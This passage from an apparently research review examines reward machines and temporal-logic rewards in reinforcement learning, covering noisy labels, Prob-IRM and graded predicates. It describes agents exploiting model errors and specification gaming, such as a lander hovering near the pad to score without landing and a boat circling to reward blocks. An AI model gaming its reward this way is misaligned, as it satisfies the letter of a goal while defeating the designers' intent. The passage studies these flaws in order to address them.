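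The 2022 paper also describes a car that must drive through a junction, collect a package and drive back without passing a red light. The car can see only forwards. If the light is usually green, a method that accepts the most likely label will label an unseen light green. The paper predicted that this would give the car an incentive to reverse through the junction. In the experiment, agents using that method failed to learn the task, and the published learning curves do not show whether any of them drove backwards. The digging robot therefore supports the paper's conclusion that agents using such methods exploit errors in their own model better than the car does.

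In a third task, a cleaning robot cannot see from outside the kitchen which chores still need doing. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already. After ten steps outside the door, a robot that treats every step as independent evidence becomes 98% sure that a given chore is done. Agents using this method also failed to learn their task. The researchers' method trains a recurrent network to predict the reward machine's state from everything the agent has seen. Averaged over eight runs, it did about as well on both the junction and kitchen tasks as an agent with perfect labels.

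*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests whether agents can learn despite noisy labels. It gives them a correct reward machine and, with a chosen probability, alters one randomly selected observation in each label. This measures how much the noise hurts performance, but it is less suited to finding agents that exploit a particular mistake, because random mistakes are harder to target than a consistent one, such as a square that always looks like gold.

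In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues have the agent learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, first appeared in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024). It keeps a probability for each machine state, learns a new machine when the current one fails to explain what happened, and gives extra rewards based on those probabilities. The 2026 version also works in continuous environments. It performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network without a machine.

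The extra rewards may be open to exploitation because they depend on what the agent believes it has done, much like the digging robot's estimate. The good overall performance suggests that any exploitation was not severe enough to ruin learning, but performance figures cannot show whether it happened. Parac and colleagues write that Prob-IRM "exploits" reward machines, meaning that it uses them to learn, not that it games them.

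### Do formulas leave less to exploit?

The argument for formulas is that they state the intention more precisely than a hand-made reward. With the formula "eventually always clean", for example, a robot gains nothing by making messes to clean up. The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks would have gained nothing by doing so under a formula that required it to pass each block once and then finish the race.

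Formulas also remove some of the weights that designers would otherwise have to choose. Li and colleagues note that if their hand-made toaster reward weights reaching the slot much more heavily than the other terms, the robot will largely ignore its gripper and obstacles. The formula requires all three at once. Because a trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't, researchers can also check whether a trajectory with a high reward satisfied it, which a hand-made reward doesn't let them do.

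A quantitative reward needs a graded function for every predicate, and somebody has to design those functions by hand. For example, Adalat and Belardinelli's "soft landing" predicate for Lunar Lander is a weighted sum of closeness to the pad, uprightness and lack of rotation, each with weight 0.33, and it counts only when closeness is at least 0.8. It does not include contact with the ground, so a lander that hovers upright near the pad, with a closeness of 0.9 and no rotation, scores 0.96 without having landed. Most of the meaning of the formula "eventually soft landing" is therefore in a hand-made reward of the kind that formulas were supposed to replace.

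Designers also still have to choose weights when a system combines several formulas or adds a second reward. In FlatWorld, Shah and colleagues varied the weight λ on the task reward. CyclER agents made no accepting visits when λ was 100 or 200 and about two per episode when it was 300 or 400, although the formula was equally precise in all four cases.

Designers also write Boolean predicates by hand and can get them wrong, as with the pendulum that had to be upright and moving. But for a Boolean predicate, the designer only has to classify states correctly as true or false. A graded predicate also requires the designer to rank the states within each group, which creates many more chances to make a mistake.

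A low satisfaction probability can reveal some of these mistakes, but not all. If the functions rank failures badly, an agent may settle for a failure that scores well, and its satisfaction probability will be low. But if they rank successes badly, the agent will choose the wrong way to succeed and still have a high satisfaction probability, as with the care robot that keeps away from people. Graded rewards often help agents learn, but their scores for successful behaviour need as much scrutiny as their scores for failure.
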